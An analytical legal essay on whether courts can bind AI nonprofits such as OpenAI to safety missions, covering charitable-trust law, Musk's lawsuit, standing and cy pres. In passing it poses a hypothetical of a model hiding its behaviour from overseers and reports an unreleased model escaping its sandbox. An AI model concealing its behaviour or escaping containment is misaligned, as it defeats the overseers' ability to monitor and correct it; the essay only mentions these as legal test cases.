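The two methods can lead to different results for the same laboratory. Suppose a nonprofit laboratory with $100 million and 300 employees has always let an outside group test its models before release. The board votes 5 to 2 to end outside testing because it thinks the laboratory's own tests are better. In response, 270 employees resign, start a new nonprofit that keeps the old policy, and claim the $100 million.

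Under *Watson*, courts defer to a church's highest body only if the church has a hierarchy. A court that extended this rule to the laboratory would treat the board as the highest body and accept its decision that its own tests serve the mission. The board would then keep the money, even though 90% of the staff disagree.

A court using neutral principles would read the charter, the bylaws, the gift agreements and the state's nonprofit law. If all the money came from general gifts and the bylaws leave testing policy to the directors, the board wins again. Employees do not acquire a nonprofit's property by working there or by leaving together, even if they have a great deal of bargaining power, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to quit.

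The results differ if the bylaws say that the board may end outside testing only if two-thirds of the staff consent. Under neutral principles, the court would enforce that rule like any other bylaw and declare the vote invalid. The employees still would not own the $100 million, but the board would have to resume outside testing or get the required consent. A court that gave the board as much deference as the Serbian Orthodox Church received in 1976 would accept the board's reading of the bylaws, even if that reading was wrong.

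The methods can also lead to opposite results. Suppose the laboratory belongs to a larger foundation, as St. James belonged to the Episcopal Church, but holds the $100 million in its own name. The foundation's rules say that its laboratories hold their property in trust for the foundation. The foundation condemns the vote and recognizes the departing employees as the true laboratory. Under deference, the employees win. Under the strict approach, the board keeps the money unless the laboratory itself agreed to the trust, because the foundation cannot declare a trust over money it does not own. A hybrid court would ask whether the laboratory had promised to follow the foundation's rules. If it had, the foundation would probably get control of the $100 million and could put the employees in charge of it, as the National Grange could with its reorganized California branch.

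## When a gift to a nonprofit binds it to a purpose

If a court decides a charity dispute from documents, the most important ones are those that set the terms of gifts to the charity. Those terms determine how much of its existing money an AI nonprofit's board can use for a new purpose. Two rulings in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI have addressed whether his donations came with binding terms, but neither gave a final answer.

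### What turns a gift into a trust

Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists three elements of a charitable trust: trust property, the settlor's intention to create a trust, and a charitable purpose. For an AI laboratory, the charitable purpose should be easy to show, but the other two are harder.

A trust must hold property, and this requirement may exclude donated work. Musk said he had contributed his time, expertise, reputation and contacts as well as money. OpenAI (2025) argued in a motion to end the case before trial that nobody can put skill or labor into a trust. The judge did not rule on the point. If OpenAI is right, researchers who took lower pay to join a laboratory because of its mission gave it nothing that a trust could hold.

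The main difficulty is determining what the donor intended. Only a gift for a specific purpose creates a trust, and it is hard to classify a gift whose purpose matches what the charity already does. OpenAI argued that such a gift is general, because asking a charity to keep its public promises adds nothing to them. The IRS instructions for charities' annual returns similarly require a donor's restriction to be more specific than the limits in the charity's own articles and bylaws. OpenAI's returns and audited accounts listed no restricted gifts, and according to OpenAI, Musk had access to them and did not object.

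Gonzalez Rogers found no case law to support OpenAI's argument. Even the Restatement's medical research example involves a gift to a research hospital, which would be doing such research anyway. A donor can therefore create a trust for work a charity already does, but only by requiring the charity to do it. Two donors to a laboratory could easily write almost identical emails, yet one who gives because the laboratory seems careful has made a general gift, while one who gives on the understanding that the money will pay only for careful work may have created a trust.

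### Trustee or owner

A trustee normally cannot change a trust's purpose, but a nonprofit corporation can usually amend its purposes. Lawyers have long disagreed about how far that power extends because they disagree about how a nonprofit corporation holds its property.

On the trust view, a nonprofit holds all its assets much as a trustee would. OpenAI's motion quotes a 1953 decision in which the California Supreme Court said that all the assets of a purely charitable corporation are "impressed with a charitable trust" because of the purposes declared in its articles. On the corporate view, the nonprofit owns its assets, its directors owe duties like those of business directors, and it may amend its purposes as state law allows. Under both views, directors may not keep the money, and restricted gifts are enforceable. The views differ on what happens to unrestricted money after a change of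 purpose, and on how strictly to judge directors who have a conflict of interest.

A Massachusetts case addressed what happens to unrestricted money. The Hahnemann Hospital began in 1892 as a nonprofit dedicated to homeopathy. It had no building until 1940, when a trust created by Mary Ida Converse finished paying for one. Many other people later gave money. In the 1980s the board agreed to sell the hospital to a for-profit company and turn the charity into a grant-making body. The attorney general sued to stop the sale. While the case was pending, the board amended the charity's purposes to include convalescent homes and "any activity that promotes the health of the general public."

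In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital*, Abrams (1986) wrote for the state's highest court that the charity could amend its purposes. The attorney general wanted to limit amendments to those that served the "dominant charitable purpose," but the statute contained no such limit. However, the new purposes did not apply to all the money the hospital already held. One donor, Converse, had required the hospital to adopt her trust's terms, and its bylaws included a promise that they would "never be so amended as to be inconsistent therewith." Abrams treated this as a promise to every donor. The board could therefore spend gifts made before the amendment, including those with no conditions attached, on hospitals and convalescent homes but not on public health in general. It could spend unrestricted gifts made after the amendment on any of the new purposes.

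The decision depends on an unusual bylaw, and Abrams called the relationship between the hospital and the trust unique. But the opinion also addressed a broader question that the court did not need to decide. The hospital had claimed that a charity could amend its purposes and then spend all its unrestricted funds on the new ones. Abrams replied that this would give charities "unfettered discretion" and that donors could not be sure their money would go to similar causes. The attorney general had argued that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection, which Abrams thought was "no doubt" correct. Massachusetts later passed a law requiring charities to notify the attorney general before they sell substantially all their property and materially change their activities.

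In April 2020, OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, changing the 2015 wording that it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" to "will seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable." If a court adopted Abrams's broader remark, gifts made before April 2020 would still be subject to the open-source wording. Those gifts include all but the last few months of Musk's payments, and probably most of the $133.2 million that OpenAI reported receiving in donations between 2016 and 2020. The old wording was weak, though, because a board that had to "seek to" publish its technology "when applicable" could decide that a particular model was too dangerous to publish and still comply.

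Delaware courts start from the corporate view. Their leading case concerned a family foundation that Fred Kirby created in 1931. By the 1980s his grandson, also called Fred, was the foundation's only member and so could choose its directors. He secretly made his wife and four children members, and together they removed his three siblings from the board. The siblings sued, and Delaware's attorney general joined them.

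Walsh (1991), in *Oberly v. Kirby*, wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that corporate law governs the directors of a charitable corporation, and that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of decisions that are valid on their face. But people who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets," and they have no power to do anything that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals. Fred Kirby had treated his siblings badly, but he had not threatened the work of the foundation, whose assets grew from $15 million to $195 million while he ran it.

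The court also reviewed a deal in which the directors had a personal interest. In 1985 the foundation exchanged its shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors owned a lot of Alleghany stock, and the foundation never hired an investment bank to check the price. Trust law almost completely prohibits trustees from making deals in which they have a stake. The Delaware court instead asked whether the exchange was fair to the foundation, and upheld it. Directors of a Delaware AI nonprofit who own shares in its for-profit arm could therefore approve a deal between the two if the terms were fair to the nonprofit.

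Suppose a laboratory's certificate commits it to developing AI safely, and it receives $30 million in general gifts and $10 million for outside safety testing. The board then amends the purpose to "developing AI," and donors give another $20 million for general use. Under both the trust view and the corporate view, the $10 million must still pay for outside testing, and the board can spend the new $20 million under the amended purpose. The original $30 million must still go to safe development under the trust view, unless a court changes the purpose, while under the corporate view the board can spend it on anything that counts as developing AI.

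The difference may shrink over time. The American Law Institute published a Restatement on charities in 2021. Its introduction, quoted in Jenkins Law Library's *Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, describes the aim as "a single law for charities" whatever their legal form. A Restatement becomes law only where courts adopt it.

### Why two states' laws apply to OpenAI

The law of the state that charters a corporation normally governs its internal affairs, such as how it chooses directors and what powers they have. OpenAI's nonprofit is chartered in Delaware, so OpenAI argued that a California statute on who may sue over a nonprofit's misuse of charitable assets did not apply to it. The statute covers nonprofits organized under California law, and according to OpenAI, no court had ever applied it to one from another state.

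Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because the internal-affairs rule does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had its main place of business in California, built up its charitable assets there, and allegedly breached its duties there. She therefore used California law to decide whether Musk's gifts could have created a trust.

Delaware law determines whether OpenAI's board has validly amended the certificate. But if the board then spends money from earlier gifts on the amended purposes, a California court could apply California law to those gifts and rely on the 1953 decision to restrict the money to the old purposes. A Delaware court would be more likely to ask whether the board had threatened the charity's goals.

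### The two rulings on Musk's gifts

In late 2024 Musk asked the court to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the lawsuit continued. He had no contract or gift agreement, so he relied mainly on emails. In June 2015 Altman had described plans for a nonprofit whose technology would be used "for the good of the world," and Musk had answered "Agree on all." In April 2016 Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because no single company or person should control AI's power. In September 2017, after the founders had discussed a for-profit structure, he refused to give more money "until you have made a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

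OpenAI pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning it into a for-profit himself. It also submitted a February 2025 letter in which he and other investors offered $97.4 billion for all its assets. The offer was hard to reconcile with his claim that the assets should stay where they were.

Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request in March 2025. In her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she described the emails as "highly suggestive" but called Musk's chance of proving a trust a "toss-up." That was not enough for an order before trial, which requires a likely win or something close to it. She added that if a trust did exist, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and she offered an early trial. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took her to mean "that there might well be a charitable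 trust" but that she needed more evidence, according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). Her doubt was about whether anyone had created a trust, as *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* argues, and not about Musk's standing, as some commentators thought. She had accepted his standing for the purposes of that motion.

By January 2026, Musk had testified that he attached two terms to his gifts, open source and nonprofit status. OpenAI argued that these terms only repeated its public commitments. It also pointed out that Musk had given most of the money through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities such as those run by Vanguard and Fidelity. The donor takes a tax deduction immediately and can then only recommend where the money goes. OpenAI said that Musk could not impose terms on money he no longer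 owned, and that the funds had imposed none.

Musk argued that the general-gift rule applies only to ordinary members of the public, not to a charity's founders. The judge called this "novel, and unsupported" but did not need to decide it. She also rejected OpenAI's argument about donor-advised funds. The funds had done what Musk advised, and a different rule would leave a large share of charitable trusts without enforcement. She found a genuine dispute over whether Musk had attached the two terms and sent that question to trial.

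The evidence on that dispute had not moved decisively toward either side, but the January standard was easier for Musk to meet. To avoid a trial, OpenAI had to show that the evidence left nothing to dispute, and evenly balanced evidence could not show that. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The September 2017 email exchange comes closest to an offer and an acceptance, but even it could have bound only part of Musk's money. A donor can set a condition on later gifts, but it is much harder to attach one to money the charity already has. Musk had stopped his $5 million quarterly payments before that exchange, and after he left the board in February 2018 he gave just under $10 million, all of it for rent. For the earlier payments, he had to rely on the vaguer emails of 2015 and 2016.

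### What could make a safety purpose binding

Musk did not claim safety as one of his terms, so no court has ruled on whether donors to OpenAI made safety binding. The same reasoning can be applied to the documents in which AI organizations usually promise safety. A document is more likely to bind a gift to safety if it predates the gift, the organization accepted it as a condition, it requires something definite, and the board cannot change it alone.

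A certificate of incorporation covers the most money because it limits how a nonprofit can use every gift, including gifts with no conditions. Even OpenAI accepted this in its case against Musk, where its lawyers wrote, "All charitable donations are made subject to public undertakings like these." But the specific purpose in OpenAI's 2015 certificate was to fund AI technology, and in the 2020 version it is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity." An objector can argue that unsafe AI benefits nobody, but a board that releases a risky model will say that it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. The board would find it much harder to argue around a certificate that required outside testing before every release. It could still try to amend the certificate, and objectors would then need the trust view, or a bylaw like Hahnemann's, to protect gifts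 already made.

A donor's email can bind only that donor's money, but it can be much more specific. The Delaware case shows how such a message can fail. Allan Kirby, the younger Fred's father, left the foundation about a million Alleghany shares. In a 1966 letter, he said he wished that later generations of the family would take an interest in managing it. The court called this a "legally insignificant expression of his hopes for the future," because he could have had the certificate amended and had not. The letter could have helped only if the certificate had been ambiguous. Because the letter was about who would run the foundation, the case doesn't settle whether a letter about how to spend a gift would be binding. But a judge could easily read many emails between founders and donors as mere expressions of hope too.

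Altman did write that safety "should be a first-class requirement" in the email to which Musk replied "Agree on all." This is weak as a trust term because Altman was describing a plan for an organization that did not yet exist, and he gave safety a high priority without identifying anything that OpenAI had to do or avoid. The term would be stronger if a donor wrote that they were giving $5 million on condition that the laboratory let outsiders test each model before release, and the laboratory replied that it accepted before taking the money.

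A published charter falls between the two. OpenAI's lawyers listed its Charter among the documents that define its general purposes, which helps an attorney general more than it helps a donor. If the Charter states what OpenAI is for, even unrestricted gifts should serve it. But OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, after Musk's quarterly payments had ended, so it is poor evidence of what he was promised when he made them. A board can also replace a web page more easily than it can amend a certificate, which requires a filing with the state. A charter would be far stronger if the bylaws incorporated it, as Hahnemann's bylaws incorporated the Converse trust.

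The legal force of a founding blog post depends on whether it asks for money. Musk relied on a California law that requires charities to use donations for the purposes they declared when seeking them. OpenAI answered that only the attorney general can enforce this law. It also argued that the law covers appeals to the public but not requests to an organization's own members, who included Musk until 2018. A post that invites the public to fund safe AI could therefore create a duty even if no donor could sue over it. Such a post would resemble Chalmers's address in the Free Church case. OpenAI's 2015 announcement is weaker evidence of such a duty because it reported that backers had already committed $1 billion.

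Safety frameworks are the most precise of these documents and probably the least binding. In a framework, an AI developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, more than three years after Musk's last payment. The company that builds the models usually writes the framework and keeps the right to revise it, and much of the money behind those models comes from investors rather than donors. If a nonprofit's certificate requires it to develop AI safely, its framework is still good evidence of what it thought that involved. A donor could also make a gift conditional on the laboratory following a particular version, and later revisions would not change the terms of that gift.

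## What counts as abandoning a safety mission

Even when a purpose clearly binds a laboratory's money, someone still has to decide whether the laboratory has abandoned it. People use that word for four different things. Take a charity whose founding documents commit it to developing AI safely for the public's benefit:

- It gives up the purpose if it stops doing that work, for example by becoming an advertising business.
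- It changes the means if it replaces outside testers with its own staff but still aims at safe AI.
- It fails at the purpose if it tries to build safe systems and one of them does serious harm anyway.
- It reinterprets the purpose if it keeps the words but decides that they require something new, for example that "safely" means building powerful systems before anyone less careful does.

Directors have no authority to abandon a purpose that binds money they already hold. They can usually change how they pursue it, unless a donor made a particular method a condition of the gift. Failing to achieve the purpose is not in itself a breach. A cancer charity that pays for 20 years of research and finds no cure has kept to its purpose, although its directors may be liable if they were careless. Reinterpretation is the main difficulty, because a new reading can be an honest attempt to apply old words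 to new facts or a way of dropping the purpose without admitting it. Two California cases come closest to showing how judges would tell the difference.

### When a change of emphasis is enough

Osteopathy is a branch of medicine that emphasizes the muscles and skeleton and treatment by hand. From 1914, the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons trained osteopaths in California and raised donations for that work. In 1961, the state's medical and osteopathic associations agreed to end the distinction between their professions. The college's board then decided to rename it the California College of Medicine and seek accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued to stop the change.

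California's attorney general declined to act because he concluded that the change would not harm the public interest. Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, called that test "clearly incorrect." A charity must hold its assets for the purposes for which it received them, and it does not meet that duty "merely by applying the assets in the public interest." California may well have needed conventional doctors more than osteopaths, but that was irrelevant to whether the college had met its duty.

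The majority trustees' two better arguments were that the differences between the two kinds of medicine were insignificant and that the college's articles of incorporation covered "all branches of learning" related to health. Traynor left the first for trial because it was a dispute about facts. On the second, he read the phrase in context and concluded that the college could teach conventional medicine only as far as that helped to train osteopaths. According to the complaint, both kinds of school taught the same subjects with different emphasis, so a shift in emphasis could be a breach even if no course disappeared.

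The ruling was preliminary. The trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so Traynor assumed the complaint was true and decided only that it described a breach of trust. He did not find that the college had abandoned its purpose. The ruling also did not bring back the old college, which later joined the University of California and is now the medical school at Irvine.

Keeping a safety team does not settle whether an AI laboratory has abandoned its safety mission. Suppose a laboratory founded to do safety research has 100 safety researchers and 20 product engineers, and five years later it still has 100 safety researchers but has 2,000 product engineers. Objectors could argue that the laboratory, which once built products to support its safety research, now uses that research to support its products. Under Traynor's reasoning, they would be entitled to a trial on that question.

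### When a better use of the money is not enough

Queen of Angels Hospital in Los Angeles was a nonprofit corporation founded in 1927 and staffed partly by Franciscan sisters. In 1971, its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a rent of at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year after two years. The board planned to spend much of the rent on new free clinics in poor parts of the city. The attorney general objected that the charity was abandoning its main purpose.

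The trial court approved the lease, but a state appeals court reversed that ruling in 1977 in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*. The appeals court accepted that free clinics might be just as worthy as a hospital, and that the articles of incorporation listed several purposes, including "acts of Christian charity." But the charity was named a hospital, and each of the main purposes in its articles seemed to assume that it ran one. It had done so continuously for 44 years, had described itself to the tax authorities as a hospital, and had asked the public for money on that basis. The court held that it could add clinics to the hospital but could not replace the hospital with them. If it stopped running a hospital, its assets would go to the successors named in its articles, which were three other hospitals and then the archbishop of Los Angeles.

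The building would have remained a hospital under the lease. The breach was that the charity would stop running the hospital and use the rent to fund other work.

The court also rejected a settlement that would have paid pensions to the order's older sisters for their past work at the hospital. The sisters had donated that work, so the hospital owed them nothing for it, and their service gave them no claim on its property.

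The charity had argued that the First Amendment protected its decisions because of its ties to a religious order. Kaus replied, "We deal here with a hospital, not a church," and decided the case based on the charity's articles and conduct. This suggests that the American rule against courts judging departures from church doctrine does not prevent them from asking whether a secular charity has abandoned its purpose.

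### Changing a purpose with a court's permission

A charity that can no longer follow its terms can ask a court to change them. The court can do this through deviation or cy pres, and the Restatement (Third) of Trusts sets out the conditions for each.

Deviation applies to the terms that govern how a trustee manages or distributes the property. A court may change such a term, or let the trustee depart from it, if doing so will further the trust's purposes because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate. The older Restatement (Second) was stricter, requiring proof that following the term had become impossible or illegal, or that unforeseen circumstances meant following it would defeat or substantially impair the trust's purposes.

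Cy pres (from a French phrase meaning "as near as possible") lets a court replace a charitable purpose if carrying it out has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable, or if spending all of the property on it would be wasteful. The new purpose must also be charitable and reasonably approximate the old one. Courts traditionally also required evidence that the donor wished to support charity generally, not only the named project. The newer rule assumes this wish unless the terms of the trust provide otherwise. If the documents name a successor, as the articles of Queen of Angels did, the property normally goes to that successor.

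The best-known dispute over "impracticable" is also from California. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left most of her estate to help the needy and support other charitable work in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. The estate consisted largely of oil shares worth around $10 million, which sold for more than $250 million when Shell bought the company in 1979. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of the money in poorer neighboring counties. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen the increase and that the money would do far more good there. The trial judge refused in 1986, ruling that a purpose is not impracticable just because the money could be spent more effectively. This was the same principle as in *Holt*. Critics thought the decision wasted a fortune on people who needed it least, and the word "wasteful"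 in the newer rule might give the foundation a stronger argument today.

### Whether the need for capital justifies a change of form

AI laboratories justify changing form with an argument that resembles impracticability. They argue that building advanced AI costs billions of dollars, that donors do not give that much, and that investors will supply it only in return for a profit, so a charity must create a business or become one to achieve its mission. OpenAI's founders came to this view in 2017. Microsoft later agreed to invest $13 billion, nearly 100 times the $133 million that OpenAI had reported in donations.

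The cost matters only if the purpose requires the charity to build advanced AI itself. OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation committed it to funding AI research, and $133 million pays for a lot of research. OpenAI also wrote in its 2018 Charter that it would consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome." If a charity can succeed by helping others, the fact that it cannot afford to compete with them does not by itself show that its purpose is impracticable. OpenAI's best reply, also in the Charter, is that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective because advocacy alone would not be enough. A board could reasonably rely on that to raise capital, but it would be choosing a means. The relevant power is therefore deviation, and the need for capital does not justify changing the purpose.

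The Barnes Foundation, an art collection outside Philadelphia, is a closer parallel than the Buck case. Its founder, Albert Barnes, had required that his paintings stay exactly where he hung them. By 2002 the foundation was running out of money, and other charities offered to help raise $150 million if it moved into the city. A Pennsylvania judge allowed the move in 2004 as a deviation, but only after hearing evidence on whether the foundation could save itself by selling other property. Critics objected that the original setting was central to Barnes's gift, and that donors who could have rescued the foundation where it stood would fund only a move.

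Investors who will fund a laboratory only if it changes its terms are in a similar position to those donors, so a court should examine each change separately. OpenAI raised the $13 billion while its nonprofit controlled the business and investors' returns were capped. The need for capital is therefore a good argument for creating the 2019 subsidiary but a weaker one for removing the caps in 2025. To justify that step, OpenAI would need evidence that investors had refused to provide enough money on the old terms and would not have accepted a smaller change, such as a higher cap.

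Some of the evidence in *Musk v. Altman* suggests motives other than a need for capital. One objective of the restructuring plans Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022 was to remove the nonprofit from formal control in order to "mitigate private benefit risk." This refers to the tax rule against running a charity for private gain, which is a legal inconvenience, not a shortage of money. Brockman's private notes from 2017 include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The founders may still have been right about the cost of AGI, since people can hope to get rich from a plan that is also necessary, but a court could not simply accept that necessity was the only reason. No judge has had to rule on whether OpenAI met either test, because OpenAI settled the terms of the recapitalization with the attorneys general.

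Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the deal, argues that OpenAI set up the business only to finance its mission and has since turned commercial goals "from means to end." If that is right, the need for capital cannot excuse the change, because that argument depends on the business still serving the mission.

### OpenAI's mission, its Charter and the word "safely"

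OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is hard to abandon outright. The nonprofit would have to do something like stop working on AI altogether or build AGI for the benefit of a few owners. Publishing research, limiting investors' returns and testing models all look like means of pursuing the mission, so a board can change them. Even if the mission implies safety, its wording does not require any particular precaution.

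The Charter is more specific. OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions," so it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

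It would be hard to prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, because OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values, and nobody can measure the chance of building AGI within two years. Not For Private Gain still argues that the promise shows what the mission means. On its reading, OpenAI's purpose is to make sure AGI goes well, whoever builds it, and the mission might in some circumstances require OpenAI not to compete.

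OpenAI has stopped repeating its promise to stop and assist but has not formally withdrawn it, so the promise's present status is unclear. In 2025 the attorneys general required the new public benefit corporation to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. But the promise is not in the corporation's certificate of incorporation, and *Not For Private Gain* says it would have to be there to bind the company legally. On April 26, 2026, Altman (2026) repeated the mission in *Our principles* and listed five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He did not include the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. OpenAI (2026) used the same five principles in its June policy agenda and did not mention the Charter, although the Charter was still on its website that month.

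Under the mission statement alone, dropping the promise would be a change of means. A board could say circumstances have changed since 2018, when OpenAI had few serious competitors. But the Charter's reason for the promise was that a race would leave no time for safety. If that danger remains, a court would want to know what OpenAI is doing about it instead. Altman wrote that there may be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." That addresses the same danger but doesn't specify what would trigger such a period or commit OpenAI to stop competing.

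OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the change in the filing for 2024. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In the return for 2024, signed in November 2025, it was only to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity."

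However, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the wording for each year from 2016 and shows that "safely" first appeared in the filing for 2022, not in every earlier filing as Fortune (2026) reported. The versions before 2022 mentioned "safe AI technology," so the mission referred to safety in some form from 2016 until the 2024 filing. The new sentence is close to the mission in the 2018 Charter, and the 2024 return still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its description of the year's work.

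A tax return cannot amend a certificate of incorporation, so the deletion did not change OpenAI's legal purpose. It is evidence of how OpenAI describes that purpose, as the hospital's tax statements were in *Queen of Angels*. An objector could use the older filings to argue that OpenAI had long understood its purpose to include safety. OpenAI could answer that the word "safely" had little influence on donors, who gave the nonprofit only about $5 million across 2022 and 2023. The loss of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is at least as significant, because that phrase ruled out a financial constraint on OpenAI's work.

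### Three disputed changes

In the first case, a charity's purpose is to develop AI safely. It raises $40 million with appeals that feature a promise to pause training if a model ever hides its behavior from the people overseeing it. Two years later, a model does. The board deletes the promise and keeps training, but leaves the mission statement unchanged.

The board will say that a pause was only a means, and for general gifts that is the natural starting point. The best evidence against that argument would be the fundraising material. Traynor and Kaus both considered what the charity had told donors, so an appeal built around the pause would be much stronger evidence than a line on a website. If the board's minutes record a finding that new monitoring would catch the behavior better than a pause would, the board has replaced one precaution with another. But if they mention only a competitor's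 upcoming release, the objectors have a good argument that the board put something else ahead of safety.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. That pause would be a counterexample if the board also argued that no serious laboratory can realistically stop. If some donors made a pause a condition of their gifts, the board would need a court's permission to spend that money without pausing. This permission, called deviation, would be hard to get because it depends on circumstances the donors did not anticipate, and they wrote the condition for this very event.

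In the second case, a laboratory founded to reduce the dangers of advanced AI announces that it will build the most powerful models as fast as it can, because otherwise a less careful developer will get there first. Many people in the field sincerely believe this. Altman and Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI," though they also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

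A judge can ask whether the board believes that racing is safest and acts on that belief, which is easier than deciding whether the belief is correct. Suppose the laboratory says that a six-month lead will give it time to make its models safe. Spending those six months on safety work would fit that explanation, but releasing each model immediately and using the lead to win customers would not. Private messages like Brockman's notes could show whether the safety argument came before or after the decision. It would also help to know whether the board had ever identified a result that would make it slow down. If no result would, the safety argument is probably not guiding its decisions. The laboratory should win if its records and spending match its explanation, even if the judge thinks the strategy is unwise. But it cannot win by showing only that its products are good for the world, which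 is the test that Traynor rejected.

In the third case, a laboratory holds $100 million that donors gave for AI safety research. The board closes the research program and gives the money to charities that treat malaria and cancer. This is giving up a purpose, and the reasoning in *Queen of Angels* covers it almost exactly. The board might well save more lives this way, but that would not help its case. Cy pres would require evidence that safety research had become impracticable, which the board probably could not show if competent researchers elsewhere would take the money. Even if it could, the court would look for the nearest purpose, such as computer security research, before it considered malaria.

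OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in December 2024, was a less extreme version of this case, since it would have left the nonprofit to pursue charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science." Under the deal it completed in 2025, the nonprofit kept control of the company and committed $25 billion to two areas: health and curing diseases, and technical work on AI resilience, meaning protection against the risks AI creates. The mission is broad enough to cover some medical grants, especially for using AI to find treatments. Kaus allowed the hospital to run clinics as long as it kept running the hospital, and the OpenAI Foundation can similarly fund medicine as long as it keeps overseeing the development of AGI. To show that the foundation had stopped overseeing it, an objector would need evidence such as safety reviews that never changed a decision, or directors who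 approved whatever the company proposed.

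## Who may sue, and how long they have

Someone who can prove that a laboratory has abandoned its purpose must also have the right to sue and must do so in time. Elon Musk had standing to sue OpenAI, but a jury found that he sued too late. The trial therefore ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

### Who can enforce a charitable purpose

Depending on the state, these people can ask a court to enforce a charitable purpose:

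- The attorney general, who sues on behalf of the public.
- A trustee, or a director of a nonprofit corporation, who can sue the others.
- The settlor, in some states.
- Someone with a special interest, meaning a stake in the charity's work that sets them apart from everyone else. A resident of a charity's retirement home might have one.

Members of the general public cannot sue. A laboratory that promises to benefit humanity has about eight billion beneficiaries, and if each of them could sue, it might spend its donations on lawyers. It could also face contradictory demands, such as one to publish its models and another to keep them secret. Leaving enforcement to one official avoids these problems but makes the public depend on someone who may be busy, badly informed or unwilling to act.

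The California Supreme Court reduced that dependence in 1964 in *Holt*, a case that three trustees of the osteopathic college brought after the attorney general declined to act. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, according to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Traynor let the trustees sue. He wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation," but thought the danger came from the general public and not from trustees, who are few and already responsible for running the charity.

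Under this rule, two dissenting directors on a laboratory's board of seven could sue the other five even if the attorney general did nothing. But they should sue before they leave the board, because a director who resigns in protest first may give up the best claim to standing. Gonzalez Rogers noted that Musk had not been affiliated with OpenAI for several years, so he could not rely on his former board seat. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the suit after losing the seat.

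### Whether donors can sue

Traynor also remarked that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes have an interest in the trust, but no donor was suing in that case, so the remark did not settle the question. A California appeals court went further in 2005 and let a donor sue in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. The donor had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery to support basic research, and the chair was to move to another California medical school if UCLA did not meet the gift's conditions. UCLA accepted the money but, according to the donor, never appointed anyone qualified. OpenAI later argued that this donor had a right to get the money back, but Gonzalez Rogers pointed out that the chair would have gone to another school instead.

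The Restatements changed in the same direction. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, published in 1959, expressly said that a settlor could not sue to enforce a charitable trust. The corresponding section of the Restatement (Third), from 2012, lists the settlor among those who can. The Restatement (Third) justifies the change by citing the need to honor donors' reasonable expectations and improve enforcement.

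In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), Connecticut's highest court held that a donor who has completed a gift cannot sue to enforce its terms unless the donor expressly reserved the right to do so. The foundation had given the university money for scholarships in medical fields, and the university later closed its nursing school. The foundation alleged that the university had moved the scholarship money into its general funds. Only the attorney general could take up the foundation's complaint.

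Musk would almost certainly have lost at this stage in Connecticut because he had no written gift agreement and so had reserved no right to sue. At a 2025 hearing, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a contract, and his lawyer replied that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust" (Fortune, 2025).

In California, Gonzalez Rogers found that Musk had standing both as a settlor and through a special interest. OpenAI objected that California courts had never adopted the Restatement's 2012 change. She answered that those courts had built their trust law on the earlier Restatement and now looked to the newer one for guidance. Her reading is reasonable, but a federal judge's view of state law does not bind California's courts. A state judge could still limit donor standing to cases like *L.B. Research*, where a detailed agreement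 set the terms.

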